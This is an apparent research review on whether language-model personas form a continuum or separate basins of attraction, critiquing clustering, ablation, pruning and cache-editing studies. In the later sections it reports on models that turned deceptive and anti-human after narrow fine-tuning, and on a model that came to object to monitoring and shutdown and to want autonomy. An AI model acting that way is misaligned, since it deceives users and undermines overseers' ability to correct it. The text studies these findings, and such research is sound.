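None of these studies tests directly for sparsely occupied regions between personas. The slow drift in individual conversations, the natural-sounding characters between distant personas and the gradual weakening in Llama 3 suggest a continuum. The scattered fictional characters and the distinct units for political views suggest separate groups, but sparse sampling or differences in the source texts could explain the scatter, and the distinct units would also fit a continuum. Counts of components, intrinsic dimensions and effective ranks can be the same for a continuum and for separate groups, so they cannot distinguish between the two.

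A direct test of whether personas form a continuum would keep single responses instead of averages. Researchers could write instructions that change in small steps from one role to another, such as from a consultant to a ghost, and use separate questions to find the direction that distinguishes the two. If personas form a continuum, responses to the middle instructions should fall in the middle along that direction. If there is a gap, most of those responses should fall near one end or the other, though their average might still be in the middle.

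Researchers could start with the model responses that Lu and colleagues collected, plotting all the responses for a role such as *robot* without first sorting them into full and partial performances. Two peaks would suggest that the model tends either to remain an AI playing a robot or to become the robot. A single broad peak would suggest that the judge had split a continuum into separate categories.

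## Repeating a clustering with other settings

Sorting a model's performances into full and partial ones requires a cut-off, and a different cut-off would give different groups. A simple check is to repeat the analysis with other settings and see what changes.

Suppose we cluster each of two sets of six points on a line using single linkage, which puts neighbouring points in the same cluster if they are no further apart than a threshold. The table shows the number of clusters.

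| Threshold | Points at 0, 1, 2.2, 3.6, 5.2, 7 | Points at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5 | 2 |
| 1.3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 2 |

A researcher who tried only a threshold of 1.7 would report two clusters in both sets. In the left-hand set, that result disappears if the threshold changes by 0.2. The right-hand set has two clusters at every threshold from 1 until they merge at 8.

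### Persistence across thresholds

The persistence of a partition is the range of thresholds over which the algorithm returns it. The division into two has a persistence of 0.2 in the left-hand set and 7 in the right-hand set. Chance alone produces some persistence. If we fix two points at 0 and 12 and scatter four more between them at random, the division into two has a persistence of 2.4 on average, and of 7 or more about 3 per cent of the time.

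Stability under resampling can be high even for an arbitrary cut through a continuum. Persistence avoids this weakness, because evenly spaced points go straight from six clusters to one as the threshold rises, without forming two or three. But single linkage is sensitive to stray points. Adding a point at 6 to the right-hand set replaces the gap of 8 with two gaps of 4, so the algorithm goes from three clusters to one without returning two.

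HDBSCAN is less sensitive to stray points, and it scores each branch of its tree by how long the branch persists as the threshold is gradually lowered. It measures this with λ, which is 1 divided by the threshold. For each point in a cluster, it takes the λ at which the point leaves and subtracts the λ at which the cluster appeared. The cluster's score is the sum of these differences (*Mixed Data Clustering Survey and Challenges*, 2025).

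In the right-hand set, each group of three appears when the threshold falls below 8 (λ = 0.125) and breaks up when it falls below 1 (λ = 1). Each point contributes 0.875, so the two groups together score 5.25. The cluster of all six points lasts from λ = 0 to λ = 0.125 and scores 0.75. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) describes how the algorithm works up the tree, comparing each cluster's score with the total for the clusters inside it. Here it keeps the two groups because their total is higher.

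HDBSCAN's result still depends on the minimum cluster size. If we set it to four, neither group qualifies as a cluster, and the result no longer reflects the gap between them. Using λ also gives more weight to small distances. A cluster that survives while the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.1 gains 5 per point, but one that survives from 8 to 1 gains only 0.875. A small clump in a dense region can therefore score higher than a division with a much wider gap.

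HDBSCAN's Python version can also return the smallest branches of the tree, regardless of their persistence. *Significance Mode Analysis (SigMA) for hierarchical structures* (2022), a paper on finding groups of stars, warns that random fluctuations in density strongly affect these clusters.

### Adding up all the thresholds

Another option is to combine the results from every threshold. Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, did this to measure the diversity of robot teams. He started with Shannon's entropy,

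H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of robots in each group. The entropy is 0 if all the robots are in one group, 1 for two equal groups and 2 for four.

This measure depends heavily on the threshold. Imagine four similar robots and a fifth whose behaviour gradually becomes more different. H jumps from 0 to 0.72 when the fifth robot crosses the threshold and forms its own group, then stays the same however different it becomes. Balch therefore calculates H at every threshold h and takes the area under the resulting curve, which he calls hierarchic social entropy:

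S = ∫ H(h) dh, from h = 0 to infinity

We can apply this to the points on the line, using single linkage to form the groups. In the right-hand set, every point is separate up to a threshold of 1, so the entropy is 2.58. The entropy is then 1 up to a threshold of 8, and 0 after that. The total is 9.6, compared with 3.8 for the left-hand set.

A high total doesn't imply separate groups, though. Six points spaced evenly, 4 apart, score 10.3, more than the set with a real gap. Balch designed hierarchic social entropy to measure how varied a collection is, and it rises when the points are further apart. To look for groups, we would need to plot H against the threshold instead of using only the total. In the right-hand set, H has a long flat stretch at 1, which shows that two equal groups persist.

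### The same units grouped by causes and by effects

A partition that persists across almost every threshold under one measure of distance may disappear under another. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested how much the choice of measure matters. They trained 270 small networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, to recognise handwritten digits, and kept the 249 that were at least 80 per cent accurate.

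The researchers measured the similarity between units in four ways. Two are upstream measures, which depend on what drives the units:

- **Covariance:** whether their activations rise and fall together across images.
- **Input sensitivity:** whether they respond similarly to small changes in the pixels.

The other two are downstream measures, which depend on what the units affect:

- **Output sensitivity:** whether small changes in the units have similar effects on the network's outputs.
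- **Loss interaction:** whether changing one unit alters the effect of the other on the network's error.

Counting the versions with and without normalisation, this gave eight measures. For each one, an algorithm searched for the partition with the highest modularity, calculated from similarities instead of links. The algorithm also determined the number of clusters, which was rarely more than six.

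Lange and colleagues then compared the partitions of each layer, using a score between 0 and 1 that is high when one partition predicts the other. They report usually good agreement among the upstream measures and among the downstream measures, but "little agreement" between the two families. They had expected all eight measures to give broadly consistent results.

Suppose one unit detects sevens with a bar through the stem, and another detects sevens without one. They are rarely active on the same image, so an upstream measure may separate them. Both push the network towards answering "seven", so a downstream measure may group them together. Neither grouping is wrong, because the first is based on which images activate the units and the second on how the units affect the network's answer.

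How well the measures agreed depended on training. With little regularisation, even the upstream measures agreed poorly with one another. With a strong L1 penalty, the upstream measures agreed moderately with the unnormalised downstream ones. Some disagreement may also come from random steps in the search for the best partition. Running the search twice with the same measure would show how much.

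The researchers repeated the analysis on 500 untrained networks and found the same division between upstream and downstream clusters, slightly stronger than in the trained networks. Training also had little effect on the number of clusters. Finding four or five modules is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to divide its work into that many parts.

The study may also explain why dropout made the weights more clusterable in Filan and colleagues' experiments. Lange and colleagues found that dropout raised modularity more than L1 or L2 regularisation did, with little change in the number of clusters. They conclude that dropout makes units within a cluster behave like near copies of one another, perhaps so that one can replace another that is switched off. Such a cluster is real, but it provides redundancy and need not be a module with its own function.

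### One neuron with two or three concepts

The cut-off matters even when the distance measure stays the same. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) wanted to separate the unrelated things that a single neuron responds to. They took the 100 images that most strongly activated a given neuron in a late layer of Inception-V3, an image classifier.

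They measured Euclidean distances between these images using the activations of all 2,048 channels in the layer, then built a tree with Ward's method and cut it at a height of 15. They used the number of branches as k for k-means. After removing outliers, they dropped clusters with fewer than five images and averaged each remaining cluster to get a direction for one concept.

One neuron responded to apples and to sports scenes, and three of its top images showed net-like patterns. Cutting the clustering tree at a height of 15 gave three clusters, but any cut between about 16 and 28 gave two. The net-like cluster had too few images to keep, leaving two concepts. The result depended on both the height of the cut and the minimum cluster size.

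Another neuron responded to underwater scenes, some of which included scuba divers. A cut between about 14 and 17 gave two clusters, and a higher cut gave one. Both neurons represented more than one concept at the researchers' setting, but the underwater neuron would have counted as representing only one at a cut of 18. Their finding that most of the neurons they examined responded to several concepts also depends on this setting.

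The wider range for apples and sports suggests a clearer division, but a wide range is weaker evidence with Ward's method than with single linkage. Ward's merge heights depend on the sizes of the clusters as well as the distance between their centres. If evenly spaced points on a line merge into pairs, then fours, and so on, the last merge is 2.8 times as high as the one before, so a wide range of cuts gives two clusters even though there is no gap between them. For the apple and sports neuron, the ratio is only about 1.75. A line is an extreme case, so a single cloud with the same covariance as the activations would again be a fairer baseline.

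The choice of images could also create a gap. An image that is between two concepts may activate the neuron less strongly and so fall outside the top 100. Including images from the neuron's whole activation range would show whether there are intermediate cases.

O'Mahony and colleagues also tested the concepts on eight people. Participants always spotted an image that belonged to a different concept, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97 per cent of the time. This shows that the groups have coherent themes, but not that the network separates them, since people could easily tell divers from coral even if the network represented a continuum between them. The researchers treat the cut as a way for users to choose how fine the concepts are, and suggest that it may help to view concepts as varying continuously.

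Later methods for splitting neurons involve similar choices. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) cuts its clustering tree at a distance of 0.5. *DUNE* (2026) uses HDBSCAN and measures distance differently, by comparing which units in the previous layer caused each activation.

### An identity that depends on pooling

In the preprint *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026), an independent researcher, asks whether a language model represents an AI agent's identity in a stable region of activation space. The experiment used a 609-word Russian document describing the priorities, memory and way of reasoning of an agent called YAR. Vasilenko compared this document and seven paraphrases of it with descriptions of seven other agents, such as a legal adviser and a fitness coach.

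Vasilenko ran each document through Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the activations over all its tokens. At all three layers tested, the averages for the YAR documents were much closer to one another than to those for the other descriptions. The result was the same with Gemma 2 9B. The separation remained when the other descriptions had the same headings and commands as the YAR document, so format explains little of it.

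The result disappeared when Vasilenko used only the last token. The table shows cosine distances at layer 8 of Llama. Cohen's d, in the last column, is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Pooling | Text | Among YAR documents | YAR to other agents | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Whole document | 0.0106 | 0.0260 | 1.91 |
| Average | First 512 tokens | 0.0141 | 0.0248 | 3.09 |
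| Average | First 256 tokens | 0.0106 | 0.0153 | 2.37 |
| Last token | Whole document | 0.234 | 0.238 | 0.05 |
| Last token | First 512 tokens | 0.761 | 0.747 | −0.17 |
| Last token | First 256 tokens | 0.760 | 0.772 | 0.13 |

Vasilenko argues that the last token mainly reflects what is likely to come next, while the average captures meaning spread across the document. This is plausible, but the average also reflects the text's subject and vocabulary, which the paraphrases share. The result is therefore as much about shared content as about identity. Lu and colleagues averaged over the model's replies for each of their roles. Doing the same for replies given after the model has read each document would come closer to testing the character it adopts.

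The shortened documents don't help much with the last-token result. A text cut off after 512 tokens may end mid-sentence, and its last token then depends on where the cut fell. This may be why the distances are about three times as large for shortened documents as for whole ones.

The reported p-values, below 10⁻²⁷, also make the evidence look stronger than it is. They come from a test that treats the distances as independent, but all 84 distances (28 among the YAR documents and 56 between them and the others) come from only 15 documents. Each YAR document contributes to 14 distances, so one unusual paraphrase would affect all 14.

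A permutation test can account for this dependence by shuffling the labels of whole documents. There are 6,435 ways to choose eight documents from 15, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6,435, or about 0.00016. The separation would probably still be significant, because at layers 8 and 24 of Llama every distance among the YAR documents was smaller than every distance to another agent. But the result would apply only to one agent's description, and adding more paraphrases of that description would not show that it holds for other agents.

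The values of d are also hard to compare. The usual formula divides by the standard deviation within groups, which would give between 4.1 and 4.4 for whole documents. The reported values of about 1.9 fit a formula that divides by the standard deviation of all 84 distances instead. That version of d can't exceed 2.12 for groups of these sizes, so the 3.09 for shortened documents must come from a different formula and doesn't support the claim that shortening the documents amplified the effect. The raw difference between the averages fell from 0.0154 to 0.0107.

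Vasilenko limits the main claim to geometry. Documents with the same meaning occupy a tighter region, but the experiment doesn't show that the model's state is pulled towards that region, although the word "attractor" suggests it is. Vasilenko reports that paraphrases of a simpler description, of a financial analyst, also formed a tight cluster, and concludes that such clustering is a general property of language models.

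The YAR documents were slightly closer together than the analyst documents, which Vasilenko attributes to YAR's richer description. Length could also explain the difference, because the YAR document was about four times as long, and averages over more tokens tend to vary less.

### SAE features at different dictionary sizes

The SAE features available for clustering also depend on the dictionary's size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

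The researchers matched features from different dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their directions. They called a feature in the larger dictionary novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7. When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the larger dictionary's features (43 per cent) were novel. One novel feature responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3.

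The count depends on the similarity threshold. The researchers used 0.4 for Gemma, partly because of how features on either side of it affected reconstruction. Adding a feature below the threshold to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the feature carried information the dictionary lacked. Adding a feature above the threshold tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice.

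Features above the threshold were often finer versions of those in the smaller dictionary, but some combined several of them. Leask and colleagues illustrate the combined features with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent every coloured shape with six features, two of which are active at a time. A larger one can use nine features, one for each coloured shape, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. Training rewards few active features, so it favours the combinations.

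This would change the result of clustering even though the network is the same. Suppose the six original directions are perpendicular and each combined feature points halfway between its colour and its shape. The six features of the small dictionary form no clusters, because they are all equally far apart. In the larger dictionary, "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the four features that share its colour or its shape, and 0 with the other four. The nine features can be grouped equally well by colour or by shape.

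To look for such combinations in a real model, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It approximated each direction using about four of 2,304 more basic ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

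Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advise researchers to try several. If a smaller dictionary for GPT-2 Small has a single feature for compass directions, the number of features in Team Steer's compass cluster depends on the autoencoder's dictionary size. The existence of a group of related directions would be a more reliable finding than their number, provided that the group appears at several sizes.

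### What to vary

A robust report would vary at least seven settings:

| Setting | Useful variations |
|---|---|
| Layer | An early, a middle and a late layer |
| Pooling | The average over the response, the last token, and single tokens without pooling |
| Distance | Euclidean and cosine distance and, for units, a measure based on their effects |
| Algorithm | One that favours compact groups, such as k-means, and one that looks for dense regions, such as HDBSCAN |
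| Number of clusters | A range of values, with a test that allows the answer to be one |
| Sample | New inputs, including some written to fall between the proposed groups |
| Random seed | New starting points for the clustering and, where affordable, a newly trained network or autoencoder |

Seven settings with three options each give 2,187 combinations. Changing one setting at a time takes only 15 runs but misses cases where the effect of one setting depends on another, so running a random selection of combinations is a reasonable compromise. Researchers should choose the options in advance and report how well all the partitions agree, for example with the adjusted Rand index. If they report only the clearest partition out of hundreds, even data without groups may appear to have them.

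Agreement also needs a baseline, which researchers can get by running the same combinations on a single artificial cloud.

Upstream and downstream measures may group the same units differently because they describe different relationships, and a report can present both groupings. If two runs that differ only in their random seed produce different groups, the disagreement has no such explanation and is evidence against the groups.

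Changing the number of clusters in k-means is especially informative because it shows whether a boundary stays in place. On the evenly filled line, the boundary in the middle disappears when we ask for three clusters instead of two. With the points at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, the same change splits one of the groups but keeps the boundary between 2 and 10. Hierarchical clustering can't provide this test, because lowering the cut on a tree always keeps the earlier boundaries.

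## Ablation, steering and editing as tests of the groups

Repeating a clustering with other settings shows how much the groups depend on the researcher's choices, but not whether the network uses those groups. To test that, researchers have to intervene inside the network, for example by removing a group of neurons or pushing activations in some direction, and see how the output changes.

### What an intervention should show

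If a group of neurons is a module, removing it should impair one function more than removing the same number of random neurons does, and leave other functions mostly intact. In an example with invented numbers, suppose a model can do arithmetic and translate, and we measure how many percentage points of accuracy it loses on each task when we remove neurons.

| Neurons removed | Loss in arithmetic | Loss in translation |
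|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 3 |
| Group B | 2 | 35 |
| Random groups of the same size | 8 | 7 |

The result from ablating group A would be weak evidence on its own, because arithmetic might just be easier to damage than translation. The result from ablating group B rules out that explanation, and ablating random groups shows how much damage comes from losing any neurons.

Slices of a continuum can produce the same pattern. Imagine 1,200 neurons that each respond to movement in a slightly different direction and together cover all 360 degrees. Removing 100 neighbours leaves the network blind to a 30-degree sector, while removing 100 at random takes out only about one neuron in twelve in every sector. Any 100 neighbours would pass this test. We could look for a boundary by shifting the removed group in small steps. In the continuum, the blind sector would shift with the group and stay equally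 sharp. With two modules, removing a group with half its neurons in each would partly impair both functions, and the damage would be most selective when the group matched one module exactly.

The equivalent test for personas is to push the model slightly away from a persona and then stop. If the persona is a basin of attraction, the model should return to it.

### Lesions in image classifiers

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) ran lesion tests on image classifiers in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They clustered neurons by their weights, as in the earlier work with shuffled networks, or by how strongly their activations were correlated. They then divided each cluster by layer and silenced each piece in turn. For each piece, they also silenced 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

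Even a cluster that does more damage than all 19 random groups is not strong evidence on its own, because that happens by chance one time in 20. The researchers therefore combined the ranks of all the clusters in a network. They converted each rank into a number p between 0 and 1, where a low p means that the cluster did more damage than most random groups, and calculated

Fisher statistic = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

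Clusters no different from random groups would score about 0.98 on average. The researchers also compared the size of the damage with the average for random groups, on a scale where 1 means no difference. These are the results for clusters formed from weights across the whole network:

| Network and data | Fisher statistic, accuracy lost | Average size of accuracy loss | Average unevenness across classes |
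|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The first two columns of numbers show that three of the networks contain some unusually important clusters, although their typical cluster is not unusually important. In these networks, the average cluster did less damage than a random group, but the Fisher statistic is well above 0.98. This can happen because the statistic gives most weight to the lowest values of p. If half the clusters did more damage than all their random groups and the other half did less, the statistic would be about 1.86.

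The last column comes closest to testing for separate functions. It compares the image class that a lesion harmed most with the one it harmed least. In all 20 combinations of network and clustering method tested, lesioning a cluster harmed the classes more evenly, on average, than lesioning a random group. This is partly because a lesion that does little harm can't harm classes very unevenly. But in VGG-16, lesioning clusters did more total damage than lesioning random groups, and the damage was still more even.

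These clusters therefore don't correspond to classes, but they could still have other functions, such as detecting fur, which would help identify cats, dogs and bears. To test this, Hod and colleagues generated images that excited a whole cluster at once, and found that the neurons in a cluster were usually easier to excite together than those in a random group. In the CIFAR-10 network, the advantage was large only for clusters of neurons with correlated activations, which the method had selected for responding together. In VGG-16, clusters formed from weights also had a small advantage, which is better evidence because the clustering didn't use activations.

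Redundancy could explain why some clusters are important. Lange and colleagues suspect that dropout produces clusters of near copies of one neuron. Removing such a cluster would delete every copy, while removing random neurons would leave some copies of each neuron. Hod and colleagues recommend using their tests to screen for groups that deserve closer study, and the results support that use better than they support a claim that the whole network divides into modules.

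### Subnetworks chosen to differ

Lesion tests remove a group and check what the model can no longer do. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead kept the weights that seemed important for a persona and set the rest to zero, without further training. The personas included Myers-Briggs personality types, characters from books and television, and tendencies such as seeking power or wealth.

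The researchers ran a small set of calibration texts, 128 by default, through the model for each persona. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the average strength of the activation it acts on. For each output neuron, they kept the highest-scoring weights, often the top 40 per cent. The list of weights to keep is called a mask.

A second method, contrastive pruning, favours weights whose input activations differ between two opposing personas. The table shows how often Llama-2-13B gave the answer that matched the persona.

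| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 41.0% | 44.0% |
| Pruning | 51.5% | 54.5% |
| Contrastive pruning | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.0% | 71.0% |

Each test question has one answer that shows the tendency and one that opposes it, so guessing would presumably show the tendency about 50 per cent of the time. Compared with that baseline, contrastive pruning had a clear effect on wealth-seeking but a small one on power-seeking. Another version of the pruning method switched the model to a chosen Myers-Briggs type in up to 75 per cent of attempts.

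Contrastive pruning can't show that these subnetworks were in the model all along, although the title implies they were. The method excludes weights chosen for one persona from the mask for the opposite persona, so the two masks are disjoint however similar the personas are. It would also return two disjoint masks if we randomly split the texts for a single persona into two groups.

Without this rule, the masks for opposite types hardly differed. Ye and colleagues report average differences of 1.34 per cent between introverts and extroverts and 0.76 per cent between judging and perceiving types. If these figures are the share of all weights on which two masks disagree, and each mask keeps 40 per cent of the weights, then the introvert and extrovert masks have about 97 per cent of their weights in common.

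For power-seeking and wealth-seeking, the researchers report this overlap directly, as 40 per cent with ordinary pruning and 18 per cent with contrastive pruning. Two random masks would overlap by 25 per cent if each kept 40 per cent of the weights, and by 43 per cent if each kept 60 per cent, so we can't judge these figures without knowing how many weights the masks kept. It is also odd that two similar personas share far fewer weights than two opposite ones, though the two sets of figures may come from different settings or definitions.

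The activations also suggest that the masks have much in common. In a middle layer, the activations of the models pruned for two neighbouring types, INFJ and INFP, had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with each other but only 0.44 with those of the original model, so most of what pruning changed was the same for both types. The researchers chose this pair to illustrate a failed switch, so other pairs may differ more.

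Ye and colleagues tried to show that the masks reveal real pathways by restoring one weight matrix at a time. After pruning for INFP, Llama-3-8B scored 17 to 3 in favour of feeling over thinking on a questionnaire. Restoring one early MLP matrix changed the score to 11 to 9, while restoring an attention matrix left it at 17 to 3. They conclude that the MLP weights were necessary for the persona. But that MLP matrix has 3.5 times as many weights as the attention matrix, so restoring it undoes more of the pruning. Restoring the same matrices after pruning with a random mask would show how much of the change is specific to INFP.

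Pruning barely affected general ability. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 67.5 per cent to between 65.3 and 66.8. This is useful in practice, but it means each mask contains most of what the model needs for any task, not just a persona. A closer match to a lesion test would remove only the weights unique to one mask, then check whether that persona weakened and the others did not.

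The results show that a model is flexible enough to behave differently when we delete different weights, but not that those weights are separate in the intact model. One experiment suggests a continuum: a mask that combined 70 per cent of an introverted subnetwork with 30 per cent of a thinking one shifted the model part of the way towards both traits.

### What roleplay personas share with the Assistant

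*Many Are My Names* (August 2026) looks for what personas have in common instead of maximising the difference between them. It compares three settings in Gemma 3 4B: the default Assistant, four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and stories that the model writes about characters. The comparison uses 42,500 samples, most of them responses to emotional messages.

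The study examined SAE features in three layers, mostly on the tokens between the user's message and the reply. It kept features that passed these filters:

- They were active in at least 40 per cent of samples, or 60 per cent for features measured on the words "you" and "I".
- They were not spread almost evenly across the Assistant, the four roles and the stories.
- Those measured between turns also stayed active when the researchers reworded the instructions.
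- Steering with them had a consistent effect on the model's writing.

This reduced 31,357 active features in the middle layer to 225. A feature then counted as present in a setting if its average activation there was at least half its highest average in any setting. A feature with averages of 10 in stories, 6 in roleplay and 4 for the Assistant would be present in stories and roleplay only. With a cut-off of 40 per cent, it would be present in all three.

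| Features present in both settings | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and roleplay | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Roleplay and stories | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Assistant and stories | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, where the Assistant shared 27 to 45 features with roleplay in each layer and at most four with stories. In Gemma, a shared feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples for the Assistant and for every role, including the dog. Most features linked to the Assistant's traits and identity were active in no more than 2.2 per cent of stories. The study concludes that a roleplay persona keeps a core of Assistant features and adds others, while story characters lack that core.

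The filter for evenness makes this contrast look sharper than it is. A feature active in every Assistant and roleplay sample passes only if it is active in fewer than about 17 per cent of stories, so the filter removes features common to all three settings before the comparison. But it treats features shared by roleplay and stories in the same way, so it doesn't explain why roleplay has so much more in common with the Assistant than with stories.

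The prompts could also explain this. The Assistant and the four roles answered largely the same messages from emotional users, while the story prompts asked for a story about an everyday concept. A feature for comforting the user is unlikely to be active if the user hasn't expressed any emotion. Asking for a story in which a character answers one of the emotional users' messages would be a fairer comparison.

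The steering results don't have this problem. Several of the Assistant features changed how the model played a role but did not affect story characters. As a control, the researchers steered with 50 random directions in each layer. Between 40 and 72 per cent of these passed the same test for a consistent effect, so the test is lenient. But none of the random directions made the model behave more like the Assistant.

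The study also found features that seem to switch the model into an immersed way of writing. One was active in 7.7 per cent of Assistant samples but in at least 90 per cent of samples for each role. When active, it was about as strong in Assistant samples as in roleplay. This suggests a switch between two states, but a smoothly varying quantity would also appear to switch on, because this type of SAE sets any feature below a threshold to zero. Plotting the feature's values before the threshold is applied would show whether they have two peaks.

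In emotional conversations, a similar feature in Llama rose from zero to the level seen in roleplay by the fourth turn. This is an average over 12 conversations, so it could hide sudden jumps.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) provides further evidence that personas share machinery. It found a direction that predicts which tasks the Assistant prefers, then tested steering along it in six personas. On average, the chance of choosing the favoured task rose from about 5 to about 95 per cent, and steering had an effect in all six. The study notes that the direction may instead track how closely the model follows its persona instructions.

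### The case for basins of attraction

If roles keep much of the Assistant, they may be variations on one persona instead of separate personas. Beckmann and Butlin take a similar view, describing roles as shallow profiles on top of a few deeper personas. They cite evidence that a model that convincingly plays a historical figure still represents most facts as true or false in the same way as before it took on the role.

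Their argument for those deeper personas starts with a conversation in which a model gradually came to describe itself as conscious. They call this character Aura, a name proposed by the philosopher David Chalmers. The model's position in persona space fluctuated while it was Aura, so a persona must be a region rather than a point. If that space is continuous, the region's edge is arbitrary, and we could draw it tightly around Aura or widely enough to include mystics and poets.

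Basins of attraction, which are states that a model tends to enter and is hard to move out of, would solve this problem. The boundary between two personas would be where the stronger pull changes from one to the other. Beckmann and Butlin propose the Assistant, a misaligned or "evil" persona, and Aura as candidates.

They are most confident about the Assistant, because developers train models to adopt that character and models usually depart from it only under pressure from the user. For Aura, they cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 600 short exchanges where it claimed to be conscious. The model also began to object to monitoring and shutdown and to express a desire for autonomy, although the exchanges did not cover those subjects.

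### Emergent misalignment

The evidence for the misaligned persona comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in many other ways. Beckmann and Butlin report that Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave violent, deceptive and anti-human answers to unrelated questions, while models trained on secure code did not. Beckmann and Butlin also describe an experiment in which a model that had learned to answer a coding question with a file-deleting command wrote that it would like to invite Hitler to dinner.

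Beckmann and Butlin argue that fine-tuning on insecure code can't have taught a model what a villain would say about dinner guests. They conclude that the model could already produce such answers, and that fine-tuning made them more likely by moving its activations along an existing direction. Researchers have found directions of this kind, which cause misalignment when added to a model's activations and reduce it when subtracted.

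Two further results lead Beckmann and Butlin to propose a basin rather than just a direction. Models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and models fine-tuned on dangerous advice about extreme sports moved in highly correlated directions, which Beckmann and Butlin interpret as converging on the same region. Ududec and colleagues also report that a model that becomes misaligned during a conversation is difficult to steer back.

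The first result is good evidence that misaligned traits occur together, but traits can do so without forming a separate type. Taller people tend to be heavier, for example, but they don't form a separate group. Two models can also move in the same direction and stop at different distances. To look for a basin, researchers could fine-tune many models on different amounts of bad advice and plot where they end up. Most of the models should gather near either the original position or the misaligned one if there is a basin, and spread out between the two if there is a continuum.

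The second result is closer to what a basin predicts. However, the model's misaligned replies are still in the conversation when researchers try to steer it back, and a language model tends to continue in the manner of the text before it. This tendency might explain the resistance to steering even if the model's activations haven't settled into a basin.

### Editing the model's memory of a persona

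Beckmann and Butlin tested how a persona lasts from one reply to the next. When a transformer processes a token, each attention layer stores two vectors for it, a key and a value, in the key-value cache. Later tokens use these vectors to retrieve information. Researchers can edit the cache without changing the text of the conversation.

One experiment gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had become Aura. The experiment then shifted the stored vectors for the model's own tokens by about 15 per cent along the Assistant Axis, in layers 32 to 47, without changing the text or the vectors for the user's tokens. When asked 10 times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited model always called itself a language model. On 12 other questions about experience, morality and safety, the edit lowered the average rating from 5.5 to 2.1 on a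 judge's scale from 0 (the Assistant) to 9 (Aura).

The experiment is direct evidence that the model uses stored activations to continue a persona, rather than working it out afresh from the text alone. Beckmann and Butlin call the results preliminary. The 10 answers came from one conversation, so they show that the effect was reliable there, but not how general it is.

The result is weaker evidence about basins. A persona that persists because the model keeps retrieving it from memory doesn't need a boundary around it, just as a thermostat can hold any temperature it is set to. The edit was also permanent, so the experiment couldn't test whether the model would return to Aura after a temporary push. Repeating it with edits of 1, 2, 3 per cent and so on would help distinguish a basin from a continuum. If Aura is a basin, small edits should make almost no difference until a slightly larger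 one suddenly restores the Assistant, whereas in a continuum the score should fall steadily.

### How a continuum can resist change

Even a model that resists being moved, and returns when we let go, may have no boundaries between personas. Let x be its position on some persona axis and u the pressure from the user. In the simplest case, the model has one resting point, and at each moment x changes at the rate

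−x + u

x leaves 0 only under pressure, and returns to 0 from any distance once the pressure stops. This fits the evidence that the Assistant is hard to leave. But under steady pressure x settles at x = u, so it can settle at any position, and no position marks a border.

For two basins, we need a rule such as

x − x³ + u

With no pressure, the model now settles at −1 or 1, depending on which side of 0 it starts from. The table shows where it settles as we slowly raise the pressure and then lower it again.

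| Pressure | One resting point | Two basins, pressure rising | Two basins, pressure falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.19 | −1.19 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.09 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

If the model has one resting point, its position depends only on the current pressure. If it has two basins, it jumps to the higher one when the pressure rises above 0.385 and doesn't jump back until the pressure falls below −0.385. Between these values, its position also depends on which basin it was already in, an effect physicists call hysteresis.

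### Barriers inside a single step

Researchers have found signs of basins for behaviours other than personas. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations for two prompts after a model's first layer and gradually changed one into the other in 50 steps. When the prompts were dissimilar, the output barely changed, then jumped, then barely changed again, whereas for similar prompts it changed at a nearly steady rate. Untrained models showed no jumps, and the jumps became sharper as training went on.

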